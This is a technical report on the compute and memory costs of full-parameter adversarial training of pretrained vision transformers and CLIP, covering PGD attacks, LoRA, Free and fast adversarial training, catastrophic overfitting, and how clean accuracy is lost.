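# Why Full-Parameter Adversarial Training of Large Pretrained Vision Models Is Costly and Erodes Clean Performance

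## Pretrained vision models, adversarial examples and adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to give the right answer even when someone has altered the image slightly to make it fail. The trainer uses the model's own weights to find a small change to each training image that makes the model more likely to misclassify it, then trains the model on the altered image with the correct label. Researchers developed the method on fairly small networks trained from scratch. Many vision systems now start from a large pretrained model that already handles ordinary images well, so adversarial training has to add resistance to attack without making the model worse on those images. A common view is that updating every weight to do this takes too much computation and ruins the model's performance on ordinary images.

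### Vision transformers and CLIP

Most of the models in question are vision transformers, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches. For example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The model multiplies each patch's pixel values by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length, then adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The resulting sequence passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Self-attention recomputes every patch's vector as a weighted mixture drawn from all the patches, and a small two-layer network then transforms each vector separately. An extra vector, which belongs to no patch, gathers information from the whole image as it passes through the layers, and a final linear layer turns it into a score for each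 class. The numbers the model learns in training are its weights, or parameters. ViT-Base has 12 layers and 86 million weights, ViT-Large has 24 layers and 307 million, and ViT-Huge has 32 layers and 632 million. In a name like ViT-L/14, the letter gives the model's size and the number gives the patch width in pixels.

Pretraining sets these weights on a large general dataset. Fine-tuning continues from them on a smaller dataset, usually with a new final layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained on up to 303 million images from Google's internal JFT dataset and fine-tuned on sets such as ImageNet (1.3 million images in 1,000 classes) and CIFAR-10 (tiny images in ten classes). When pretrained only on ImageNet, ViT-Large did worse than ViT-Base, and the larger models showed their full advantage only with JFT. Much of a pretrained model's value therefore comes from data that the people fine-tuning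 it may not have, so abilities that fine-tuning erases can be hard to restore.

CLIP, from OpenAI, learned from captions instead of class labels. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image and caption pairs from the internet. Each encoder outputs an embedding, a vector of the same length for pictures and for text. For a batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairs (the cosine of the angle between the two vectors) and lowers that of the N² − N mismatched ones. To classify an image x, the user writes a prompt t for each class, such as "A photo of a cat.", and takes the class whose prompt lies closest to the image:

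$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{k}\ \cos\big(\phi(x), \psi(t_k)\big)$$

Here φ is the image encoder and ψ is the text encoder. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet this way without using any of its labelled training images, matching a standard network trained on all of them. Chat models such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo also use CLIP's image encoder to process images. Their builders keep it frozen, as Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust CLIP*, so any change to the encoder, good or bad, affects everything that depends on it.

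### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a network misclassify an image by changing it so little that a person hardly notices, and they called these altered images adversarial examples. For example, they altered varied photographs until the AlexNet classifier labelled every one an ostrich. Random noise is far less damaging. A network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly under noise that made them barely readable, but much smaller changes optimised against the network reduced its accuracy to zero.

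In symbols, z is an adversarial example for an image x with label y if the model assigns z to some class other than y while

$$\|z - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The expression on the left is the largest change to any single value in the image, and ε is the perturbation budget. Digital images store each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets the attacker change each value by at most 4 levels. The attacker can change all the values at once, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 of them. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) attacked an undefended CLIP ViT-L/14 at that budget on fifteen classification datasets, and the model scored 0% on all of them.

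### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small, where the loss measures how wrong the model's scores are for an image and its label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

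The inner maximization holds the weights fixed and searches for the permitted change δ that most increases the loss on one image. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss on these worst-case images over the data 𝒟. In practice, the trainer attacks a batch of images, takes one ordinary training step on the attacked batch, and then computes a new attack for the next batch because the weights have changed.

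If the trainer could solve the inner problem exactly and drive the loss close to zero, no permitted change would fool the model. Nobody can solve it exactly for a deep network, so the protection depends on how well the attack used in training approximates the maximum. Mądry and colleagues argued that a simple attack is good enough. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers far above the rest. This is evidence only about attacks that follow gradients, and it does not rule out an image with a higher loss that such attacks cannot find.

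The attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Each step computes how the loss changes with every value in the image and moves each value a fixed distance α in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection Π moves any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted value. For example, with a budget of 8/255, a colour value of 120/255 can range from 112/255 to 128/255. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget, which might put this value at 127/255. If the gradient for the value is +0.003, PGD uses only the sign and, with a step of 2/255, raises the value to 129/255. The projection then lowers it to 128/255. If the gradient were −0.003, the value would drop to 125/255, and the projection would not change it.

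The same step updates the whole image at once, and the trainer repeats it several times per batch. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used this budget and step size with ten repetitions. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), takes a single step of size ε. It needs much less computation, but Mądry and colleagues found that at large budgets a network could learn to resist that attack and remain defenceless against PGD.

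### Clean, robust and zero-shot accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered each image within the budget. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training at 8/255, it reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. Zero-shot accuracy, which can be clean or robust, is accuracy on a dataset the model was not fine-tuned on, with the classes given only by name.

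Robust accuracy is harder to measure than clean accuracy because it depends on the attack as well as the model, and a weak attack makes a defence look better than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced two failures of plain PGD to its fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero and gives PGD no direction for its next step. Dividing the model's scores by a constant, which does not change its decisions, made the attack work again on one such defence.

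Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that is unaffected by the scale of the model's scores. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the image that changes the model's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, queries the model with altered images and uses no gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

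AutoAttack is still in regular use, for instance in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025). The choice of attack matters less for properly adversarially trained networks. Bartoldson and colleagues put the gap between AutoAttack and a good 40-step PGD attack at about one point. The perturbation budget matters far more. Work on CLIP often uses 1/255 or 2/255, while 4/255 is standard for ImageNet and 8/255 is usual for CIFAR-10, so a robust accuracy means little unless the budget is also given.

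### Three procedures under one name

People use "adversarial training" for three procedures, and arguments about large models often slide between them.

Adversarial training from scratch starts with random weights and attacks the images throughout. Mądry and colleagues and Bartoldson and colleagues trained models this way, as did Wang and colleagues, who used web-scale data to build ΔCLIP, a robust counterpart of CLIP. An image encoder trained from scratch has no earlier abilities to forget, but the attacks add computation to the entire training run.

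Adversarial fine-tuning for one task aims to turn a pretrained model into a robust classifier for a single dataset. *FullLoRA* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this with ViT-Base on CIFAR-10, among other models and datasets. Clean and robust accuracy both describe performance on the fine-tuning dataset, so the model could lose most of what it learned about other images in pretraining without lowering either number.

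Adversarial fine-tuning of a general-purpose encoder is more ambitious, because the result has to stay useful for everything the original could do. The standard example is TeCoA, a method from Mao and colleagues that fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on attacked ImageNet images and scores them against the fixed text embeddings of the 1,000 ImageNet class names. FARE, an alternative from Schlarmann and colleagues, uses the same images without their labels. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) notes that, with these methods, robustness learned on one dataset carries over to others without further training. However, clean accuracy on those other datasets suffers. Both methods remain the usual baselines, most recently in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026).

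### Full-parameter training, LoRA and the claim

Full-parameter training can update every weight. For CLIP, this normally means every weight of the image encoder, while the text encoder stays frozen. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning freezes most of the pretrained weights and updates a small set, either some of the pretrained weights or a few added ones.

The best-known version is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) designed for language models in *LoRA*. It leaves a pretrained weight matrix W₀ untouched and learns a correction to it:

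$$W = W_0 + BA$$

W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. A square matrix of width 1,024, the width of ViT-Large, holds 1,048,576 weights. For a correction of rank 8, B and A together hold 16,384, or 1.6% as many. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained model. After training, the user can add BA to W₀ and run the model at its original speed.

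Hu and colleagues reported LoRA's savings on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Memory use during training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, mainly because the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) no longer kept running statistics for the frozen weights. The file stored for each new task shrank about ten-thousandfold. Speed improved much less, from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second on each processor. Those runs involved no attacks. In adversarial training, PGD still has to carry gradients through the frozen weights to reach the pixels, so one should not expect computation to fall as much as memory.

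This report examines the claim that full-parameter adversarial training of a large pretrained vision model takes too much compute and destroys the model's clean performance. Both concerns predate such models. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that generating attacks had taken too much compute for training on them to be practical, and that no resistant model had yet kept the best clean accuracy. Yuan and colleagues now raise the compute concern for large vision transformers, and Wang and colleagues report that adversarial training often adds five to ten times more compute to CLIP training, which is already compute-intensive.

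Whether full-parameter adversarial training takes too much compute depends on the comparison. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned all of CLIP's image encoder with about 0.2% of the compute used for the original training. Whether it destroys clean performance depends on whether one tests the model on the fine-tuning task or on everything else it could do before. The two claims also tend to draw on different procedures. Training from scratch takes the most compute, while the reports of lost zero-shot accuracy come from short fine-tuning on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues suspect that this loss comes from the narrowness of ImageNet rather than the number of weights that change, and their own ΔCLIP also updates every weight of its image encoder. If they are right, freezing most of the weights does not address the cause of the loss.

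## The computation and memory that adversarial training needs

Attacking every batch multiplies the computation in a training run but hardly changes the memory it needs. Freezing most of the weights mostly saves memory and reduces computation much less. Anyone who argues that parameter-efficient fine-tuning saves resources therefore has to specify whether they mean computation or memory.

### The cost of one training step

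Almost all the computation in a vision transformer is matrix multiplication. In the forward pass, each layer multiplies its input by its weights. In the backward pass, the training software multiplies the gradient arriving from the layer above by the weights to get the gradient for the layer's input, and by the layer's input to get the gradient for the weights. All three multiplications take the same number of operations, so this report counts each, summed over the whole model, as 1 unit. An ordinary training step then takes 3 units: 1 for the forward pass, 1 for the gradients of the activations (the intermediate vectors the model computes for an image) and 1 for the weight gradients. This count ignores the multiplications of activations by each other in self-attention, which make up only about 4% of the forward pass for ViT-Base on images of 224 by 224 pixels.

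One step of PGD takes a forward pass and a backward pass down to the pixels, which is 2 units. It needs no weight gradients, because the weights stay fixed while the attack runs. After K attack steps, the trainer takes an ordinary training step on the attacked batch for another 3 units:

$$C(K) = 2K + 3$$

With three attack steps the total is 9 units, or 3 times ordinary training. With ten it is 23 units, or about 7.7 times.

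*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives a simpler rule, that adversarial training with K attack steps takes K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. This counts every attack step as a full 3 units, which matches a common way of writing the code. Training libraries compute weight gradients in every backward pass unless the programmer switches them off. If they are left on during the attack, the total is 3K + 3 units, and K of those units are spent on weight gradients that are never used.

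| Attack steps K | Units (2K + 3) | Times ordinary training | K + 1 rule | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.7 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 7 | 2.3 | 3 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 3.0 | 4 | – |
| 7 | 17 | 5.7 | 8 | 6.4 to 8.0 |
| 10 | 23 | 7.7 | 11 | – |
| 30 | 63 | 21 | 31 | – |

The last column gives ratios of published running times. Shafahi and colleagues needed 780 minutes to train a wide convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and 5,418 minutes with a seven-step attack, a ratio of 6.9. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports 13 seconds per epoch (one pass over the training images) with no separate attack, 25 seconds with a single-step attack and 105 seconds with a seven-step attack. The ratios are 1.9 for the single-step attack and 8.0 for the seven-step attack, so the paper's code probably computed the unneeded weight gradients.

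Published ranges also differ because the added training time depends on the number of attack steps. Shafahi and colleagues say adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. Under their K + 1 rule, this covers attacks of 2 to about 30 steps. They cite an ImageNet model that another team trained on 128 processors against a 30-step attack, using 31 times the computation of ordinary training. *Double Visual Defense* gives a range of five to ten times for CLIP, which corresponds to 4 to 9 steps under the same rule, or 6 to 13 if the attack skips the weight gradients.

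The multiplier applies to every epoch, so total computation also depends on the number of epochs. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned pretrained transformers for 40 epochs against a ten-step attack. By the count above, that takes as much computation as about 307 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning. Doubling the run to 80 epochs did not improve robustness further.

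The extra computation also applies to every trial run. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, trained 32 models to find good settings. They estimated that the same search on all of ImageNet, with a small transformer called XCiT-S, would take 2,632 hours on Google's TPUv3 processors, so they used an even smaller model and 100 of the 1,000 classes. They found that dropping the heavy image distortions normally used to train vision transformers raised robust accuracy by 3.84 points. A team that lacks the computing power for such a search may well publish a full-parameter result that is worse than the method allows.

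### The extra passes of the TRADES loss

The formula 2K + 3 assumes that the trainer updates the model on attacked images alone. Many trainers use a loss called TRADES, which also includes the clean images. Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced it in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), where they split a model's error under attack into two parts. The natural error is the share of clean images that the model gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie so close to a decision boundary that a permitted change pushes them across. TRADES has one term for each:

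$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities the model assigns to the classes, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one such list differs from another. The attack searches for the change to the image that moves the model's output furthest from its output on the clean image, regardless of the correct label. A larger β puts more weight on robustness relative to clean accuracy.

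Bartoldson and colleagues counted the compute this loss needs with a ten-step attack and β = 5. The attack steps take 20 units, and one more forward pass gives the clean output that the attack is meant to move away from. The update then runs forward and backward on both the clean and the attacked batch, which takes 6 units instead of 3. The total is 27 units, or 2K + 7, which is nine times the compute of ordinary training and matches their software counter's total. They note that reusing the clean output would save one forward pass and reduce the total to 26.

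The extra 4 units can improve clean accuracy slightly. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) reports results from training every weight of a pretrained ViT-Base on CIFAR-10. Switching to TRADES raised clean accuracy from 85.0% to 86.2%, while robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 41.2% to 41.4%.

### What freezing the weights saves in computation

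When most weights are frozen, the software can skip most of the weight gradients, which take 1 unit of compute per training step. This saves up to a third of the compute in ordinary fine-tuning, but at most 1 unit in 23, or 4.3%, in adversarial training with ten attack steps. The other 22 units remain because the attack's gradients must pass through every layer, frozen or not, to reach the pixels.

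The difference is clearer in the extreme case of training only the final layer. In ordinary fine-tuning, the backward pass can then stop almost at once, so compute falls from 3 units to about 1. In adversarial training, compute falls only from 23 units to 21, because the ten attack steps still take 20 and the last forward pass takes 1.

Comparisons can exaggerate how much computation freezing the weights saves if the full-parameter code needlessly computes weight gradients during the attack. With ten steps, full-parameter training uses 33 units with those gradients and 23 if the attack computes only pixel gradients. Training with frozen weights uses about 22, which is a third less than 33 but only about one unit less than 23.

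Some methods update only a small share of the weights but still compute the gradient for all of them. Wang, Ding and Wang propose SAFT, which updates about 5% of the weights, scattered through the model's matrices, so the software computes the full weight gradient and then discards most of it. A training step took 1.114 seconds with SAFT and 1.118 with full-parameter training, and LoRA was slower than both.

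Reducing the number of attack steps saves far more computation than freezing weights. Going from ten steps to three cuts the total from 23 units to 9 while still updating every weight. Freezing saves a larger share of the total when the attack has fewer steps, since with a single step the weight gradients are 1 unit in 5.

### Weights, gradients and optimiser states

During training, the processor has to hold the weights, their gradients, the optimiser's running statistics and the activations in memory. The memory needed for the first three depends only on the number of weights, N. In 32-bit arithmetic each number takes 4 bytes, so the weights take 4N bytes and the gradients another 4N. AdamW, the usual optimiser for vision transformers, keeps two running averages for each weight, of its gradient and of the gradient's square. These add 8N bytes, bringing the total before activations to 16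 bytes per weight.

If only 1% of the weights are trainable, the processor still holds all the weights at 4 bytes each, but it needs the other 12 bytes only for the trainable ones, so the average drops to 4.12 bytes per weight.

| Model size | Full-parameter training | 1% of weights trainable | File per task, full copy | File per task, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 million | 1.38 GB | 0.35 GB | 0.34 GB | 3.4 MB |
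| 1 billion | 16 GB | 4.1 GB | 4 GB | 40 MB |
| 22 billion | 352 GB | 91 GB | 88 GB | 880 MB |

The first row is ViT-Base. The second is about the size of the largest model that Wang, Li and colleagues trained adversarially on web-scale data in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024). They also mention a vision transformer with 22 billion weights but did not attack it. For a model with 22 billion weights, the saving of 261 GB determines how many processors a team needs. For ViT-Base, the saving is about 1 GB, which is small next to the 24 GB on a consumer card like the RTX 4090.

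How much a method saves depends on where its trainable weights are. The figures for 1% assume that the software never creates gradients for the frozen weights, as with LoRA. A scattered selection like SAFT's can need a temporary gradient for every weight, which raises the average to about 8 bytes. Wang, Ding and Wang estimate 0.66 GiB for ViT-Base under AdamW's close relative Adam, compared with 1.27 GiB for full-parameter training, so SAFT saves about half instead of three quarters. (A GiB is about 1.07 GB.)

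Changing the optimiser also saves memory, without freezing any weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum keeps one running average for each weight instead of two, which cuts the total from 16 to 12 bytes per weight. Mo and colleagues found that SGD also worked better for adversarial training. Their ViT-Base on CIFAR-10 reached 49.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with SGD and 46.8% with AdamW, and clean accuracy was 2.4 points higher with SGD.

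### Why activations can dominate

The processor has to keep the activations from the forward pass in memory because the backward pass reuses them. The memory they take up grows with the batch size B, the number of patch vectors per image T, the width d and the number of layers. The number of weights grows with d² and the number of layers. The ratio of activations to weights therefore grows with BT/d, so it is higher for larger batches and higher-resolution images.

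By a rough count, a transformer layer stores the equivalent of about 16 vectors of the model's width for each patch: the inputs and outputs of its two normalisation steps, the queries, keys and values used in self-attention, the attention output, and two vectors of four times that width inside the two-layer network. ViT-Base has 12 layers of width 768 and handles 197 vectors for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so it stores about 29 million numbers, or 116 MB, per image. With more than about 12 images in a batch, the activations take more memory than the weights, gradients and AdamW states together. For ViT-Huge, the threshold is about 15 images. A batch of 128 images on ViT-Base would need roughly 15 GB for activations, and freezing 99% of the weights would save only 1 GB.

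Wang, Ding and Wang recorded a peak memory use of 6.55 GiB when they trained all of ViT-Base adversarially on CIFAR-10 with SGD. The weights, gradients and momentum account for only about 0.95 GiB of this. SAFT lowered the peak to 5.58 GiB. That saving exceeds the 0.63 GiB taken up by gradients and momentum in the full-parameter run, so some of it must come from elsewhere, perhaps from temporary buffers in the optimiser. The test's large batch reduces the share of memory that SAFT saves, but its short sequences of 65 vectors per image increase it. Wang, Ding and Wang cite both as reasons why the test is the least favourable case for SAFT, but at the usual 197 vectors the activations would be three times as large and SAFT would save a smaller share.

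Freezing weights can also reduce activation memory, because backpropagation uses a layer's input to compute the gradient of that layer's weights but not to pass the gradient to earlier layers. LoRA loses much of this saving when it adds a correction to every layer, because the gradient for its matrix A depends on the same input.

The attack itself adds little to peak memory, although Wang, Ding and Wang write that its repeated passes raise memory as well as time. The software can discard the activations from one attack step before it starts the next, and between steps it keeps only the perturbation, which is the size of the image. TRADES needs more memory because its update holds the activations for the clean and attacked batches at the same time.

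A team that runs out of memory can split each batch into smaller parts and sum their gradients, which takes almost no extra computation. It can also use gradient checkpointing, which discards most activations and recomputes them during the backward pass. This adds about one forward pass to every backward pass, including those in the attack. With a ten-step attack, checkpointing therefore adds about eleven forward passes per batch, compared with one in ordinary training, and raises the total computation from 23 units to 34.

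### Storing one model per task

Full-parameter fine-tuning produces a complete new copy of the model for every task. Ten robust versions of a model with 22 billion weights would fill 880 GB. If each version changed only 1% of the weights, one shared copy and ten files of changed weights would take about 97 GB, plus a little space to record which weights changed if they are scattered. This saving is a strong reason for a company that serves many separate classifiers to use parameter-efficient fine-tuning. It matters much less for a general-purpose encoder like CLIP's, because one robust copy is supposed to serve every task.

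### Free adversarial training

In 2019, Shafahi and colleagues aimed to eliminate the extra computation that the attack requires. A normal training step already computes gradients back almost to the pixels, so computing the pixel gradient too adds very little work. Their method, Free adversarial training, uses a single backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation.

One pass gives only one attack step, and a strong attack needs several, so the trainer repeats each batch m times in a row. Each repeat improves the perturbation slightly and updates the weights on the currently perturbed images. The next batch starts from the final perturbation. The trainer also divides the number of epochs by m, so the whole run takes about as much computation as ordinary training for any m.

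On CIFAR-10, training this way with m = 8 took 785 minutes, compared with 5,418 minutes for training with the seven-step attack. The model reached 86.0% clean accuracy and 46.8% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for the model trained with the seven-step attack.

The Free method did less well on ImageNet. With perturbations limited to 4/255, a ResNet-50 (a standard convolutional network) trained with m = 4 reached 60.2% clean and 31.8% robust accuracy in 3,016 minutes. Ordinary two-step PGD training reached 64.1% and 36.3% but took 10,435 minutes. Shafahi and colleagues nearly closed the accuracy gap by using the Free method on the larger ResNet-152, which took about 2.4 times as long to train as the ResNet-50 but still less time than the two-step run.

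More repeats also hurt clean accuracy, which fell from 71.2% with m = 2 to 58.1% with m = 8 on ImageNet at 2/255. This may be partly because the model trains on the same few images many times before it moves on, and Shafahi and colleagues raised the possibility of forgetting. This matters for pretrained models because a short fine-tuning run has few epochs to divide by m, whereas 200 epochs divided by eight still leave 25 passes over the data. The method is still in use, for example in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

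### Fast adversarial training

Wong, Rice and Kolter returned to the single-step fast gradient sign method, which researchers had abandoned as a way to train robust models. Their main change was to start the attack from a random point inside the budget instead of from the clean image. The attack then takes one step of 1.25 times the budget and clips the result back to the permitted range. By the count above, a training step takes 5 units of computation, 1.7 times as much as ordinary training. The three researchers count it as twice as much because they run two full backward passes.

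Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model to 45% robust accuracy at 8/255 in 6 minutes, while the original PGD code took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware. Most of that speedup came from using a different network, 16-bit arithmetic, and a learning rate that rises and then falls, which reduces the number of epochs needed. With the same changes, seven-step PGD training reached 45% in 17.5 minutes and Free training in 17.4, so the single-step attack itself made training a little under three times faster.

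Single-step training was also somewhat less accurate. In a longer run of 69 minutes, seven-step PGD training reached 50.7% robust accuracy, while the best single-step model reached 46.1% after 12 minutes. On ImageNet at 4/255, single-step training took 12 hours and Free training took 52. Robust accuracy was similar, at 30.2% for single-step training and 31.1% for Free training, but clean accuracy was 55.5% and 60.4%, respectively.

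### How catastrophic overfitting arises

Single-step training can also fail completely. When Wong and colleagues started the attack from the clean image, their trained model had 85.2% clean accuracy but 0.00% robust accuracy under PGD. Training also failed this way with a random start when they set the step size to twice the perturbation budget. They called this failure catastrophic overfitting.

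The weak point is an assumption inside the attack. A single step treats the loss as a straight-line function of the image:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(x)$$

If the loss is linear everywhere within the budget, moving every pixel value by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign gives the largest possible loss. If the loss curves, that full step may be harmless even though a smaller step in the same direction does much more damage. Training can therefore lower the loss either by making the model resist all permitted changes or by bending the loss surface so that the single step lands somewhere harmless, and the training objective doesn't distinguish between the two.

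Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, tracked this bending around individual images. Early in training, the loss surface is close to flat, and single-step and multi-step attacks do about equally well. Shortly before the collapse, the model's decision boundary starts to wrap around the clean image and the attacked image, with a curved region in between. That region then crosses into the wrong class, where PGD reaches it but the single-step attack steps over it. One model they trained at 8/255 kept high accuracy under a single step of 6/255, but its accuracy dropped sharply under a smaller step of 2/255.

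After that, the training attack no longer raises the loss, so the model is in effect training on clean images. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) documents this in ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Within 100 batches, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, while robust accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%. Anyone watching only the training loss and clean accuracy would think the run was going well. Even a three-step PGD attack with small steps then gave a false reading of 86% robust accuracy.

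Pan also explains why training does not recover by itself. Pan kept a running average of the model's recent weights, and this average stayed robust throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robust accuracy. Gradient descent follows the slope of the training loss, and because the loss is almost flat along this line, it does little to move the weights back.

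### Attempts to prevent the collapse

Researchers have disagreed about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that it exposes the model to more varied perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested that idea in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) and concluded that variety was not crucial. In their account, a random start makes the average perturbation shorter, and the straight-line approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. This explains why random starts fail at larger budgets, where even the shortened step is too long. Teymourian and colleagues have since revived part of the earlier idea, finding that varying the step size helps prevent collapse because the model can no longer adapt to one fixed distance.

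*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers another explanation, that a random start helps the model recover once a collapse begins. It supports this by showing that training without a random start also produced a robust model if a few batches of PGD followed each collapse. Either way, the random start mostly delays the collapse, which moved from about epoch 20 to epoch 70 in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022).

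The latest remedies monitor training for the collapse and intervene. Teymourian and colleagues compare the pixel gradients from the attack and from the weight update that follows. When the loss surface bends, the two gradients stop pointing in the same direction. In one run, their alignment began to fall about 50 batches before single-step and PGD accuracy visibly separated. Measuring it adds almost no computation because training already computes nearly everything it needs. Their method, SORA, uses the same information to adjust the step size.

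Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops too far. This prevented collapse in every run, and on CIFAR-100 it slightly beat a multi-step method with about half the computation. However, the method relies on extra loss terms to keep the average robust, and these add a forward pass on the clean images to every step. The reset failed when Pan applied it to plain single-step training.

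### Single-step training on large transformers

Most of this research still uses small convolutional networks and small images. Pan analyzes only ResNet-18. Teymourian and colleagues found that a small vision transformer was less prone to collapse, but they did not have the compute to test it on ImageNet.

The best evidence at scale comes from Wang, Li and colleagues, whose AdvXL method reduces total computation by training mostly against a weak attack and then briefly against a three-step one. The weak attack takes one step for most of their models and two for the largest, which has a billion weights. They also trained a ViT-Base on ImageNet with a single-step attack throughout. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, it reached 75.0% clean accuracy and 50.6% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, with no sign of collapse. Using three steps in the final stage lowered clean accuracy to 73.0% and raised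 robust accuracy to 52.5%. The small budget probably helped, since most of the reported collapses happened at 8/255. AdvXL starts from random weights, though, so these results do not show whether a single-step attack is equally safe when fine-tuning a model already pretrained on clean images.

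## Trade-off, forgetting and overfitting: three ways to lose clean performance

Only some falls in clean accuracy are forgetting, though papers on adversarial fine-tuning often use the word for all of them. Wang, Ding and Wang adversarially trained all the weights of a pretrained ViT-Base on CIFAR-10, and its clean accuracy on that dataset fell from 96.3% to 85.0%. This 11-point drop is on the task the model was being trained on, and it does not show whether the model also lost what it had learned from ImageNet.

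In *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021) used "forgetting" just as loosely. They argued that adversarial fine-tuning makes language models forget more than ordinary fine-tuning does. Their evidence was that the weights moved further from their pretrained values, and that a method for preserving pretrained features improved results on the fine-tuning task. Neither finding measures a lost ability, and they call distance between weights an imperfect proxy for how much the model's computation changes.

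The trade-off is the clean accuracy a model loses on a task by becoming robust on that task. Forgetting is a loss of performance on tasks or data that the pretrained model handled but the fine-tuning data did not cover. In overfitting, a model improves on its training images while getting worse on new images from the same task. In robust overfitting, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on the test images.

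### Formulas and controls

Let A(θ, D) be the clean accuracy of a model with weights θ on the test images of dataset D, and let R(θ, D) be its robust accuracy on them. Ordinary fine-tuning of the pretrained weights θ₀ on D's training images gives θ_std, and adversarial fine-tuning of θ₀ on the same images gives θ_adv. D′ is a task outside the fine-tuning data. The weights after epoch t of a run with T epochs are θ_t.

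$$\text{Trade-off} = A(\theta_{\mathrm{std}}, D) - A(\theta_{\mathrm{adv}}, D)$$

$$\text{Forgetting} = A(\theta_0, D') - A(\theta_{\mathrm{adv}}, D')$$

$$\text{Robust overfitting} = \max_{t} R(\theta_t, D) - R(\theta_T, D)$$

Each of these three causes needs a control. For the trade-off, the comparison can be repeated with networks trained from random weights. These networks have no pretrained knowledge to forget, so any clean accuracy they lose shows how much of the same-task loss can occur without such forgetting.

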